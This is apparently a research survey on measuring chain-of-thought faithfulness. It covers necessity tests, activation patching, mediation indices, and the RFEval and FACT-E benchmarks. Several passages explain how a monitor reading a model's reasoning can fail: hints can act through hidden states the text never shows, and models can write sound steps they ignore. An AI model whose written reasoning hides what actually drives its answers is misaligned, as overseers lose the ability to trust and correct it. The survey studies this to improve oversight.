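The test of necessity that takes the least compute is to pose each question twice, with and without reasoning, and count how often the answer stays the same. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues used this count to compare models of different sizes, because it predicted the results of their truncation and mistake tests. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had not needed its reasoning. Among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the one with 13 billion changed its answers more often than the smaller and larger ones. Lanham and colleagues suggested that only models of a certain capability on a task produce faithful reasoning.

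Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three model families that are now old (Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia DPO). The Pythia models showed a similar pattern, with the turning point at 1 billion parameters. In the Llama 2 family, the share of unchanged answers rose with model size.

They suspected that the weakest models kept the same answer for a trivial reason, which is that they preferred a particular letter. A model that always chooses A will give the same answer with and without reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and counted how often the model chose the same letter as before. They divided the original score by this rate:

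normalised score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning ÷ share of letters unchanged by shuffling

After the correction, the small Pythia models no longer looked especially unfaithful, but the corrected score closely tracked accuracy. A linear fit between the two explained 74% of the variation, compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues object that a model should not automatically score as less faithful for being more accurate. They suggest that capable models may hold the information from the written steps in their weights, and so can answer without writing them out.

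Their objection is sound, but the correction may itself create part of the correlation. It divides a model's score by how often the model chooses the same letter after the options are shuffled. A model that knows the answers follows the correct option to its new position. With four options, it would choose the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so the correction would multiply its score by about four. A model that always chooses A has a rate of 1, so its score would not change. The correction therefore raises the scores of accurate models in particular.

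Simple arithmetic supports the objection without any correction. When a model answers a question correctly both with and without reasoning, its two answers must be the same. If its accuracies with and without reasoning are a and b, its answers can therefore differ on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the questions. The model that Lanham and colleagues studied scored 96% both ways on ARC-Easy, so its answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions, no matter how it used its reasoning. In a presentation of the work, Bentham and colleagues ask whether larger models are really less faithful, or whether current methods just can't find the evidence. On easy questions, comparing answers with and without reasoning can't find that evidence.

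### One answer, or the ability to answer at all

A task can require written reasoning without requiring any particular piece of it. A model might fail almost every long calculation when it has to answer immediately, but succeed with any of a hundred differently worded traces. Deleting one sentence from a trace would seldom matter, because the model would write another that served the same purpose.

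Written reasoning can also be necessary for a particular answer but not for the general ability. A model may solve most problems of some kind without writing anything, but make a mistake on one of them that written steps would have prevented. PN for a set of questions is an average, so it can be low even when the reasoning was necessary for a few answers.

Anyone who wants to read a model's reasoning for signs of danger will probably care more about whether the model is able to do without it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, recommends treating the reasoning less as the model's account of itself and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. On this view, the important question is whether the model could do the dangerous task without the scratchpad. The answer can change with each new model, as OpenAI's disclosure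 about GPT-6 Astra illustrates.

A task may require reasoning even if the part that interests a supervisor does not. In 2026, Bürger and colleagues replaced the division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with a series of levels. Each level depends on both the task and the property a monitor is looking for, such as whether a patient's age influenced a diagnosis.

| Level | Requirement | Medical example |
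|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the model may not need to write anything | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once |
| 1 | The model needs the reasoning to reach the answer | It must first convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
| 2 | The model needs the reasoning to process the property itself | Age subtly biases the necessary written work, and can't be added separately at the end |
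| 3.m | Processing the property takes at least m consecutive passes devoted mainly to it | The model has to spend many passes in a row working on the patient's age |

A pass here is one run of the model's computation, which produces one token. The levels are cumulative, so a case that meets level 2 also meets level 1.

Bürger and colleagues place a case at level 1 if the model has less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without reasoning. If the model gives that answer half the time with reasoning, Pearl's probability of necessity (PN), compared with no reasoning, is at least 0.98, while his probability of sufficiency (PS) may be only about 0.49. The reasoning is then almost always necessary for the answer, but may be sufficient only about half the time.

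Level 1 rules out a trace that only justifies an answer the model could have given before writing it. The model could still reach its answer in the first third of the trace and use the rest to justify it. It also doesn't have to write about the property of interest. Even at level 3, it could be reasoning about the patient's age while writing about something else. Monitoring can therefore fail even when the model needs its written reasoning, as it did in the thyroid experiments.

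## What changes when hidden states are treated as the mediator?

In most of the experiments so far, the mediator is the wording of the reasoning. But the same words can produce different hidden states when they follow different questions, so the words and the states are different mediators and can give different effects for the same model and question.

A hint may change the hidden states at the chain-of-thought words without changing the words themselves. If it affects the answer only through those states, its effect is direct when the words are treated as the mediator and indirect when the states are. A researcher who measured the states could then report strong mediation even though a monitor reading the text found no sign of the hint.

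*MEMENTO* (2026) gives some evidence that hidden states carry more information than the words do. Its models write a block of reasoning, summarise it, discard the block and continue from the summary. They compute the summary's states while the block is still visible, so those states can keep details that the summary's wording leaves out. When the researchers kept the wording but recomputed the states without the block, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the models had learned to use the original kind of state.

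### How activation patching works

Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, is the usual way to test what a state causes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the hidden state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer.

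In the cafeteria problem, for example, the model's written reasoning is "23 − 20 = 3" and its answer is 9 when there are 23 apples. With 33 apples, it writes "33 − 20 = 13" and answers 19.

1. Run the original question and save the reasoning.
2. Run the changed question and save the hidden states at the step of interest, here the 13.
3. Run the original question and reasoning again. At one layer, overwrite the state at the 3 with the saved state from the 13, and leave the text alone.
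4. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and check whether it answers 19.
5. Repeat for other layers and steps.
6. Repeat with control patches, for example by inserting the same states at a random position, or random numbers of the same overall size at the original position.

The controls are necessary because any patch disturbs the model, which may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the patched content. Predicting a specific answer, such as 19, also helps because random damage would seldom produce it.

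The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting the changed state into the original run gives the natural indirect effect defined earlier, with the state replacing the text as mediator. Inserting the original state into the changed run gives the total indirect effect, which includes the interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out that information can bypass any state in a Transformer, because each layer adds its output to a running total that also carries earlier information forward. They used each kind of patch to rank the attention heads, which move information between positions, in several models. When the two prompts differed by one word, the two rankings in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single changed name should therefore be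 easier to interpret than swapping states between a run with reasoning and a run without it.

### When does the answer appear?

If a model computes its answer while reading the question, its hidden states should contain the answer before the reasoning starts. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using nine models and small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3", where the model has to find A. For each position and layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a variable's value from the hidden state.

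Before the reasoning began, the best probe found the final answer 17.9% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 17.8% to 26.0% of the time across the nine models. During the reasoning, probes found it almost every time. The intermediate value B was easier to find before the reasoning, with 50.5% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% in the 32-billion-parameter version, so the models may do part of the first step while reading.

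A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Kudo and colleagues also patched hidden states from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the reasoning could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the question had little effect. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the question also had little effect on the value the Qwen model wrote for B, so the model apparently made little use of any value it had computed before writing its reasoning. Each result depended mainly on the most recent equation that contained the necessary information.

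This is good evidence against the answer being fixed in advance, at least for problems of this kind. But the researchers kept the original wording of the reasoning and let the model generate only one token, so a patch to the question could affect that token only through routes other than the text. The text already read "A = 1 + 5, A =", which is all a model that can add needs to produce the answer. The experiment therefore shows a small direct effect when the text is sufficient, but leaves open whether hidden states would have a larger effect when the text is vague or incomplete.

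### Patches with a predicted answer

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared patches and text edits on the same reasoning steps. They gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups among made-up names, so that the models could not answer from memory. In an invented example, the prompt states that the keeper of Blim is Dravo, the rival of Dravo is Tesk and the rival of Morn is Pell, and asks for the rival of the keeper of Blim. The model writes "Dravo" as step 1 and "Tesk" as step 2, then answers "Tesk". In the changed version, the keeper of Blim is Morn, so the answer should be "Pell".

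For the patch, they inserted the states from "Morn" where the model had written "Dravo", then let it continue. For the text edit, they replaced the word itself. A step counted as "load-bearing" only if the model then gave the predicted answer. They used only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly in the right format, which left 224 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

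| Intervention | Predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Editing the word in the step | 88.2 |
| Patching the fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Patching the step, at the main layer (8 of 36) | 76.9 |
| Patching the same states at a random position | 11.3 |
| Patching after the answer | 0 |

The gap between 76.9% and 11.3% is strong evidence that the model used the content of its steps, because disruption alone would rarely produce the one predicted name. The effect disappeared by layer 20, presumably because the relevant information had already passed to later words from the earlier layers.

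Qwen3-4B scored between 75% and 79% at every chain length tested. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 68.4% with two steps to 29.7% with six, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's steps turn into narration as problems get harder. Lookup errors may explain part of the fall. After a patch to the first of six steps, the model has to get five more lookups right to reach the predicted answer. If each lookup succeeded 85% of the time, the average score would fall from about 93% with two steps to 69% with six, even if the model relied on every step. But such errors would produce answers that match neither the original nor the prediction, and those followed no more than 19% of step patches in the study, so errors probably don't explain the whole 39-point drop.

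The study covers one artificial task and small models from one family, with greedy decoding. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with scale, as the paper acknowledges.

### Is the lower figure the truer one?

On the same items, the text edit scored 11.4 points higher than the patch. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 only the patch did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that text edits overstate faithfulness and recommend treating text-edit scores as upper bounds.

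They found a larger gap on two-step problems (20.2 points) than on six-step ones (6.6), which supports this. Short problems are the easiest for a model to solve while reading them, and an answer reached that way might stay the same when one step is patched but change when the visible text supports a different answer.

However, the patch may miss part of what a step conveys. It changes the states at one layer but leaves the written word and the states in all lower layers unchanged. The model can still use the original name from those lower layers when it generates the next step, so a patch can fail even when the model depends entirely on the step.

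The test on the prompt suggests how much this matters. Because the names are invented, the correct answer depends completely on the fact in the prompt, yet patching that fact produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. The other 17 points must come from the limits of the patch or from later mistakes by the model. If 83% is the practical ceiling for patching, the steps' 76.9% is about 93% of that ceiling (the paper gives 96%). The text edit's 88.2% is above the ceiling, so at least some of the gap between the two methods probably comes from the patch.

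A patch can also transfer more than the name "Morn", since the inserted states come from a run with a changed prompt. If the model had already worked out "Pell" when it wrote "Morn" in that run, the patch could pass on "Pell" directly, and the step would count as load-bearing even though the model never used the name.

Text edits are not an upper bound in every experiment. In the three-digit additions of Kang and colleagues, editing one copy of a number had less effect than patching a middle layer, probably because the edited copy clashed with the other one and the model relied on the question instead. In the lookup task, the model had written each name only once. The edit still contradicted a fact in the prompt, but the model could continue because another fact in the prompt gave the next step from the new name. Text edits thus tend to score lower when they cause the model to make a correction,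 while patches tend to score lower when they leave too much of the original in place.

Patching every layer of a step at once would help separate these explanations. If the states came from a run with the original question and an edited word, the patch would be equivalent to the text edit, because later words would be computed from exactly the same states. If they came from a run with a changed question, any difference from the text edit would show what the states carry beyond the word. Until someone does this, there is little reason to treat the lower figure as more accurate. The text edit is also more relevant to a supervisor who reads the words, provided that the model doesn't correct it.

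### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measure damage and don't predict a particular answer. They give a model a prompt with reasoning and one without. At one layer, they replace the states at the reasoning's positions with states from the prompt without reasoning, and record how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls. Call this drop R. As a control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and average the drop over several draws. Call this C. An increase counts as a drop of zero. The CoT Mediation Index for that layer is:

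index = max(0, R − C) ÷ (R + C)

The index is set to 0 if R + C is below 0.0001, and the denominator has a minimum of 0.001. If R is 0.6 and C is 0.2, the index is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. Because the index is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the effect is. With no control drop, a drop of 0.002 and a drop of 2 both give an index of 1.

On 20 StrategyQA questions, most models had a positive index in only a few layers. The index averaged 0.082 across all layers for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for Phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but lacks the same training in reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that this training matters more than size. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, had the highest average, 0.123.

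Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000, although the lookup study found that most of its steps affected its answers. The tasks differ, but the prompts probably explain more of the discrepancy. For StrategyQA, the "reasoning" was a set of facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset, not text the model wrote. The prompt without reasoning went straight from the question to "Final answer" and the answer itself. Since the researchers matched states by position, the states that replaced the start of the reasoning may have come from the answer. Such a patch could supply the answer while removing the reasoning, which would make R small.

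The control has a related weakness. Both prompts begin with the question, and a state depends only on the text before it, so swapping states at the question's words changes nothing. Control patches can have an effect only at positions after the reasoning, close to the answer.

The near-zero scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, are even less informative, because the prompts contained no reasoning for the model to bypass. They went straight from the sentence "Let's think step by step" to an answer.

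The GSM8K prompts did include worked solutions. The researchers tested 20 of these prompts on DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model. The index was 0 on five problems, and the highest score was 0.868. They report that problems needing more computation tended to score higher. However, the three problems where the model gave the correct answer the lowest probability scored 0.575, 0 and 0.868, which doesn't show a clear pattern.

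Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index does not necessarily mean the model bypassed its reasoning. A model may read the reasoning in its early layers and move the information to other positions, in which case patching the reasoning's positions in later layers would have no effect.

### Moving reasoning states into a direct answer

Other researchers patch in the opposite direction, inserting some of the states from a run with reasoning into a run where the model has to answer immediately. This is closer to a test of sufficiency. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tried it on GSM8K in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 8.7% and 19.8% of the problems without written reasoning. They took the state at one word of the reasoning, inserted it at the end of a prompt that asked only for the answer,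 and let the model continue.

For more than 99% of the problems, at least one such patch led to the correct answer, including most of those where the written reasoning had gone wrong. That figure counts a problem if any patch succeeded, and a 150-token trace patched at 16 layers allows 2,400 tries. The average success rate at a given layer of Llama-3.1-8B was between 18% and 33%. Random states of the same size still worked in 20.7% of the cases where a real patch had succeeded.

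The patched models often wrote out steps despite being told not to, so a patch may switch the model into step-by-step reasoning without giving it the solution. Results from Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. Patching in states from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, against 22.0% for the last quarter, and patching in states at verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, against 19.2% at the results of sums. If the patches worked by delivering the answer, late states and calculated results should have done best.

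Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched smaller units, the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. On GSM8K problems, they moved features from a run with chain-of-thought prompting into a run without it. This raised the log-probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B, but in Pythia-70M it had no reliable benefit and often did harm. Randomly chosen features often helped the larger model more than the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information is spread widely across features.

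The result provides little evidence about written reasoning as a mediator, because the patched state came from the last token of the prompt, in the second layer, before the model had written any reasoning. One prompt contained three worked examples and the other contained none, so the transferred features may represent the examples or their format. Each condition also had its own autoencoder, so a given feature number need not correspond to the same feature in both, which might explain why randomly chosen features did so well.

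Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoid the mismatch by using one autoencoder for both runs. They find the features active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, remove them from the direct run, and measure how far the answer's probability falls. Across five models and four datasets, removing shared features lowered the probability far more than removing random ones. But they selected cases where both runs gave the same answer, so the shared features probably include some that represent that answer. Removing those would lower its probability whether or not the reasoning had any influence. A case study also found that some of the shared features with a causal role never appeared in the wording of the reasoning.

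## Can a model rely on wrong reasoning or ignore sound reasoning?

A model can rely on faulty reasoning, and it can also write sound reasoning and then ignore it. Reasoning is sound if its steps are true and support the conclusion, regardless of how much they affected the answer. Mediation measures estimate how much the reasoning affects the answer, not whether it is sound. This holds whether the mediator is the text or the hidden states.

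In the cafeteria problem, a model can reach the correct answer, 9, in all four combinations:

| | The model uses its reasoning | The model ignores its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | It writes "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" and copies the 9. | It writes "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9", but its 9 comes from a sum it did internally while reading the question. |
| Flawed | It writes "23 − 20 = 4, 4 + 6 = 9" and copies the 9. The two errors cancel out. | It writes "23 − 20 = 5, 5 + 6 = 11", but answers 9 from its internal sum. |

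A correct answer therefore rules out none of the four cells. A wrong answer rules out only the top left cell, because a model that relied completely on sound steps would have answered 9. In the other cells, the model might rely on "5 + 6 = 11" and answer 11, or write either set of steps and then answer 12 because of a hint. Identifying the cell requires checking the steps, which gives the row, and intervening on them, which gives the column.

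Sound reasoning that the model ignored is probably the most misleading case for a supervisor, who can check every line, find nothing wrong, and still learn nothing about what produced the answer. When a model relies on flawed reasoning, the supervisor can at least see the error. Correcting the error may not correct the answer, though. Somov and colleagues found that models generally followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that removed them.

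### Right answers after wrong steps

In 2024, Bao and colleagues checked whether correct reasoning steps went with correct answers in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date. For arithmetic, they converted the steps into equations and compared these with the correct ones. For GSM8K and three sets of logic problems (ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA), two of the researchers checked 200 traces per task by hand. The figures are percentages of all responses.

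| Task | GPT-3.5: wrong steps, right answer | GPT-3.5: right steps, wrong answer | GPT-4: wrong steps, right answer | GPT-4: right steps, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit addition | 64.8 | 0 | 74.4 | 0 |
| Three-digit multiplication | 0.4 | 44.0 | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ProofWriter | 28.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| FOLIO | 12.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| LogiQA | 11.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

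GPT-4 got 99.8% of the additions right, but only about a quarter of its traces had correct steps. A common error was to take the wrong digit from one of the numbers. GPT-3.5 did better on these sums when it had to answer immediately (96.2% correct) than when it wrote out steps (67.4%), so it must have had another way of doing them.

The multiplication results are harder to interpret. The steps multiply the first number by each digit of the second, and the model must then add the partial products in its answer. A model could use all of its correct steps and still make a mistake in the addition, so correct steps before a wrong answer don't establish that it ignored them. On the tasks they checked by hand, Bao and colleagues also counted a trace as incorrect if it failed to derive the correct answer. Under that rule, a trace before a wrong answer would almost never count as correct, whether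 or not the model used it.

### Sorting models by what changes their answers

Mismatches of this kind are only a clue to reliance, so Bao and colleagues also intervened. They wanted to know which of their four causal patterns (causal chain, common cause, full connection or isolation) best described each model on each task. They made two changes to the reasoning and two to the instruction, each time keeping the other fixed:

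- They supplied correct reasoning, for the four tasks where the dataset included it.
- They corrupted the model's own reasoning, by replacing numbers at random in mathematics and negating the last third of the statements in logic.
- They reworded the instruction, for example by telling the model to solve the problem as a chef or a detective would.
- They added a sentence to the instruction in which the user favours a wrong answer.

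If a change moved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, they drew the corresponding arrow. On GSM8K, correct reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74.2% to 100%, and corrupted reasoning lowered it to 1.8%. They classified this pair of model and task as a causal chain because the changes to the instruction moved accuracy by less than half a point. On addition, both changes to the reasoning moved accuracy by less than two points, but the user's wrong suggestion cut it from 78.2% to 22.8%. They classified that pair as a common cause, in which the instruction affects the answer but the reasoning doesn't.

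Of the 24 pairs, including those with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-70B-Chat, ten were full connections, five were common causes, five were isolated and only four were causal chains. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 but did not have more causal chains.

The causal patterns partly predicted how often the steps and the answer disagreed, with one right and the other wrong. They disagreed in 65% and 74% of cases for the two GPT models on addition, compared with 0% to 18% for the model-task pairs classified as causal chains. But reasoning can apparently agree with an answer almost perfectly without influencing it. GPT-4 was classified as isolated on LogiQA and FOLIO, meaning that neither the reasoning nor the instruction had a significant effect on its accuracy, yet its steps and answers were both right or both wrong 99% and 93% of the time.

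The test might also have missed a real influence. When GPT-3.5 kept its own reasoning, the user's wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points on 204 FOLIO questions and by 1.7 points on 600 ProofWriter questions. Only the ProofWriter drop was statistically significant, though it was smaller. Bao and colleagues accept that the classification is statistical and that every pair is a mixture. Like Paul and colleagues, they also measured effects through accuracy, so some changed answers went uncounted.

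Prompting and training changed how much the reasoning affected the answer. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the average effect of GPT-3.5's reasoning from 20.8 to 25.1 points and about halved the effect of the instruction, from 12.2 to 5.9. In Mistral-7B, the average effect of the reasoning fell from 20.4 points in the base model to 17.9 after training to follow instructions, and to 13.8 after further training on human preferences.

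### A definition that requires both

Bao and colleagues measured agreement and influence separately. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, combine them in a single definition. They divide a response into its reasoning, an optional explanation and the answer, and identify the stance of each part, meaning the answer it supports. Their definition has two conditions:

- Stance consistency requires each part to support the same answer as the text before it, or to identify openly what was wrong there.
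- Causal influence requires a change after the experimenters insert flawed reasoning at the start of the model's thinking. Either the reasoning that the model goes on to write or its final answer must support a different answer from before.

Han and colleagues score only the items where the inserted reasoning supports a different answer from the model's own, which was 73% of items on average. A model counts as faithful on an item only if the inserted reasoning had an influence and the responses with and without it are both consistent.

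Suppose a model answers 9 to the cafeteria problem, and the experimenters then insert "23 − 20 = 5, so 5 + 6 = 11". If its original response was consistent, the definition gives these results:

| What the model does next | Consistent | Influenced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the sum and answers 11 | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Reasons its way to 11, then answers 9 without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
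| Works out 9 again without mentioning the error | No | No | Unfaithful |
| Points out that 23 − 20 is 3 and answers 9 | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last row is odd because the model found the error in the text and reported it. Han and colleagues list self-correction as an example of a faithful response, but their formula counts it as faithful only if the model's final answer differs from its original one. On a task with two possible answers, that can happen only if the original response was undecided.

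The benchmark has 7,186 items. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed reasoning and GPT-5 screened it. Then o3 judged the stances, matching human annotators about 95% of the time. Across twelve open-weight reasoning models, 49.7% of responses were unfaithful. The share of faithful responses ranged from 24.2% for writing code to 70.2% for legal decisions. It was 28.1% for mathematics, 51.7% for understanding biomedical abstracts, 57.9% for checking claims against tables, 58.0% for reviewing papers and 58.3% for logic.

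The models differed even more. The last two columns show what share of each model's failures came from inconsistency after the insertion and from a lack of influence. Most of the other failures came from inconsistency in the original response.

| Model | Faithful (%) | Failures: inconsistent after insertion (%) | Failures: no influence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 68.5 | 49.4 | 46.2 |
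| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.2 | 68.9 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4 | 71.7 | 5.7 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 58.7 | 52.2 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.5 | 67.9 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.5 | 62.6 | 20.5 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 46.3 | 28.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0 | 29.0 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 68.9 | 28.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 |
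| Magistral-Small | 26.1 | 19.7 | 74.9 |

Han and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is the main cause of unfaithfulness, which holds for most of these models. But most of the inconsistency appeared only after the experimenters inserted a flawed argument as if the model had written it. The models' original responses were seldom inconsistent. Qwen3-32B's were consistent 99% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's were consistent 93% of the time.

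### What a lack of influence means here

If a response fails only for lack of influence, the model must have openly corrected the inserted text. Under Han and colleagues' formula, any change of stance in the reasoning counts as influence, so the new reasoning in such a response must still support the model's original answer. That reasoning departs from the inserted text, and a departure counts as consistent only when the model identifies the flaw. Han and colleagues describe these failures as changes of stance that never reach the answer, which conflicts with their formula.

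The published shares for each model add up to about 100%, so the categories apparently don't overlap. If so, in about 70% of the "unfaithful" responses from MiMo-7B-RL and 75% of those from Magistral-Small, the model spotted the inserted error and explained it, which is behavior a supervisor would want.

This also affects what Han and colleagues infer about training. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that rewards for format and correct answers do nothing to encourage coherent reasoning. But the resulting MiMo model, MiMo-7B-RL, failed mostly from lack of influence. Such failures made up about 37% of its scored responses, compared with 16% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone. Inconsistency after the insertion was rarer in MiMo-7B-RL,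 at about 15% against 22%. Reinforcement learning may have made the model better at catching mistakes, and the benchmark would then count that improvement as a loss of faithfulness.

The low scores for code and mathematics may have a similar cause. Han and colleagues attribute them to silent corrections, since a local error in these tasks must be fixed for the solution to work. But lack of influence accounts for just over half of the failures in both. The inserted arguments were also weaker in these tasks, and a model is more likely to reject an argument that it can easily prove wrong. Human reviewers approved 65% of the sampled arguments for code and 75% for mathematics, compared with at least 95% for every other task.

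Faithfulness in this sense had almost no relation to accuracy. After adjusting for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation was 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. We should expect this under any definition that lets a model be faithful to a bad argument. The finding also fits Bentham and colleagues' complaint that one older measure closely tracked accuracy.

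### Is consistency part of faithfulness?

It makes sense to include some consistency in the definition, because an account of how a model reached its answer should at least lead to that answer. If the steps end at 11 and the model answers 9 without comment, something missing from the text produced the 9, even if the text had a strong effect. The same is true of the AQuA example from Lanham and colleagues, in which the steps led to 6% but the model chose 4.67%.

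Requiring consistency from beginning to end is harder to defend, because the process that faithful reasoning should reflect may itself be inconsistent. Suppose a model leans towards A and then switches to B for no good reason. A text with an abrupt, unexplained switch describes this more accurately than a tidy argument for B. Under a definition that requires a justification for every switch, the more accurate text would be rated less faithful, and training a model to meet that definition could make its text smoother without changing how it decides.

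The requirement also becomes stricter when the reasoning is divided more finely. Han and colleagues treat the reasoning as one block. When they tried splitting it into steps, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 73.3% to 47.2% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's fell from 58.5% to 30.7%, because a single unexplained change at any step makes the whole response count as unfaithful. Longer reasoning has more steps that can fail this test, even if the model relies on it just as much.

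It therefore seems that a definition of faithfulness should at least require the answer to agree with the end of the reasoning. Coherence within the reasoning is better treated as a separate virtue, which a reader can check without any intervention. Reporting influence and consistency as two scores would avoid the need to settle this question, and open corrections would then show up as consistent responses with no influence.

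### Scoring the argument and not its effect

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also uses "faithfulness", but to mean something close to soundness. It defines the term by the logical connections between the steps and the correctness of what they state. The paper aims to choose the best of several chains a model wrote for the same question.

To score a chain, they cut it after a step and have a model write a flawed continuation, such as one that skips a step or uses the wrong operation. They ask the model whether the original or the flawed continuation is better, and repeat this at each cut with different kinds of flaw. The faithfulness score, F, is the share of comparisons that the original wins. Separately, they ask the model three times whether the chain is enough to reach the correct answer. The consistency score, C, is the average probability it gives to "yes", counting zero whenever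 it says no. The final score is F × C. If the original continuation wins three comparisons out of four and C is 0.8, the chain scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Language models tend to approve of their own work when used as judges. The comparison avoids this problem because the same kind of model wrote both continuations from the same beginning. Using the full score to choose among GPT-4o-mini's chains gave an accuracy of 86.6% on MATH-500, compared with 78.7% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary prompting, at 91.8% against 92.4%.

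A chain's score on this measure is not evidence of whether the model relied on it. In one published example, the problem is to find the length of DE in a right-angled triangle where sin D is 0.7 and the side opposite D is 7. The correct chain gives the hypotenuse as 10 and DE as √51, and it scores 0.998. Another chain wrongly treats DE as the hypotenuse, gives its length as 10, and scores 0. But the second chain leads directly to the answer the model gave, so a mediation test might well show that the model relied on every line of it.

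Another example asks for the value of 1 raised to an enormous power. One chain correctly answers 1 but includes an irrelevant remark about raising numbers to the power of zero, and scores 0.596. The remark may have had no effect on the answer. FACT-E can't determine this, because its interventions test whether a judge prefers the original text, not whether the model's answer changes. The score is useful for choosing worked examples to put in a prompt, where the quality of the text matters, but much less useful for finding out how a model reached a decision.

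### Testing only the correct answers

The choice of items can also make a measure of reliance depend on soundness. Researchers often test only the questions that a model first answered correctly, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with their lookup problems. RFEval does nearly the same. Its inserted reasoning always supports a wrong answer, and an item counts only if the model's own reasoning did not support that answer. On tasks with two possible answers, this leaves only the items where the model's reasoning supported the right answer or neither answer.

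Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how much such a restriction changes the result. For each item, let C be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the model responded appropriately to the edit and 0 if not. The average of A over all items, E[A], is the overall rate of appropriate responses. Among the correct items alone, the rate is E[AC] ÷ E[C], because AC is 1 only when both are 1. The gap between the two rates is then:

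gap = E[AC] ÷ E[C] − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A] × E[C]) ÷ E[C]

= Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

The last line uses only the definition of covariance, so it requires no assumptions about the model. The covariance is positive when appropriate responses and correct answers tend to occur together.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and responds appropriately to an edit on 60% of those questions but only 20% of the ones it got wrong. Its overall rate of appropriate responses is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. The covariance between answering correctly and responding appropriately is 0.48 − 0.52 × 0.8 = 0.064. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.08, the gap between the rate on correctly answered questions and the overall rate. A researcher who tested the model only on questions it answered correctly would report 60% instead of 52%.

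The same gap equals the share of wrong answers multiplied by the difference between the two groups, here 0.2 × 0.4. It is zero when a model gets every answer right and, for a given difference, larger for less accurate models. Comparing a strong and a weak model only on their correct answers could therefore favour the weak one.

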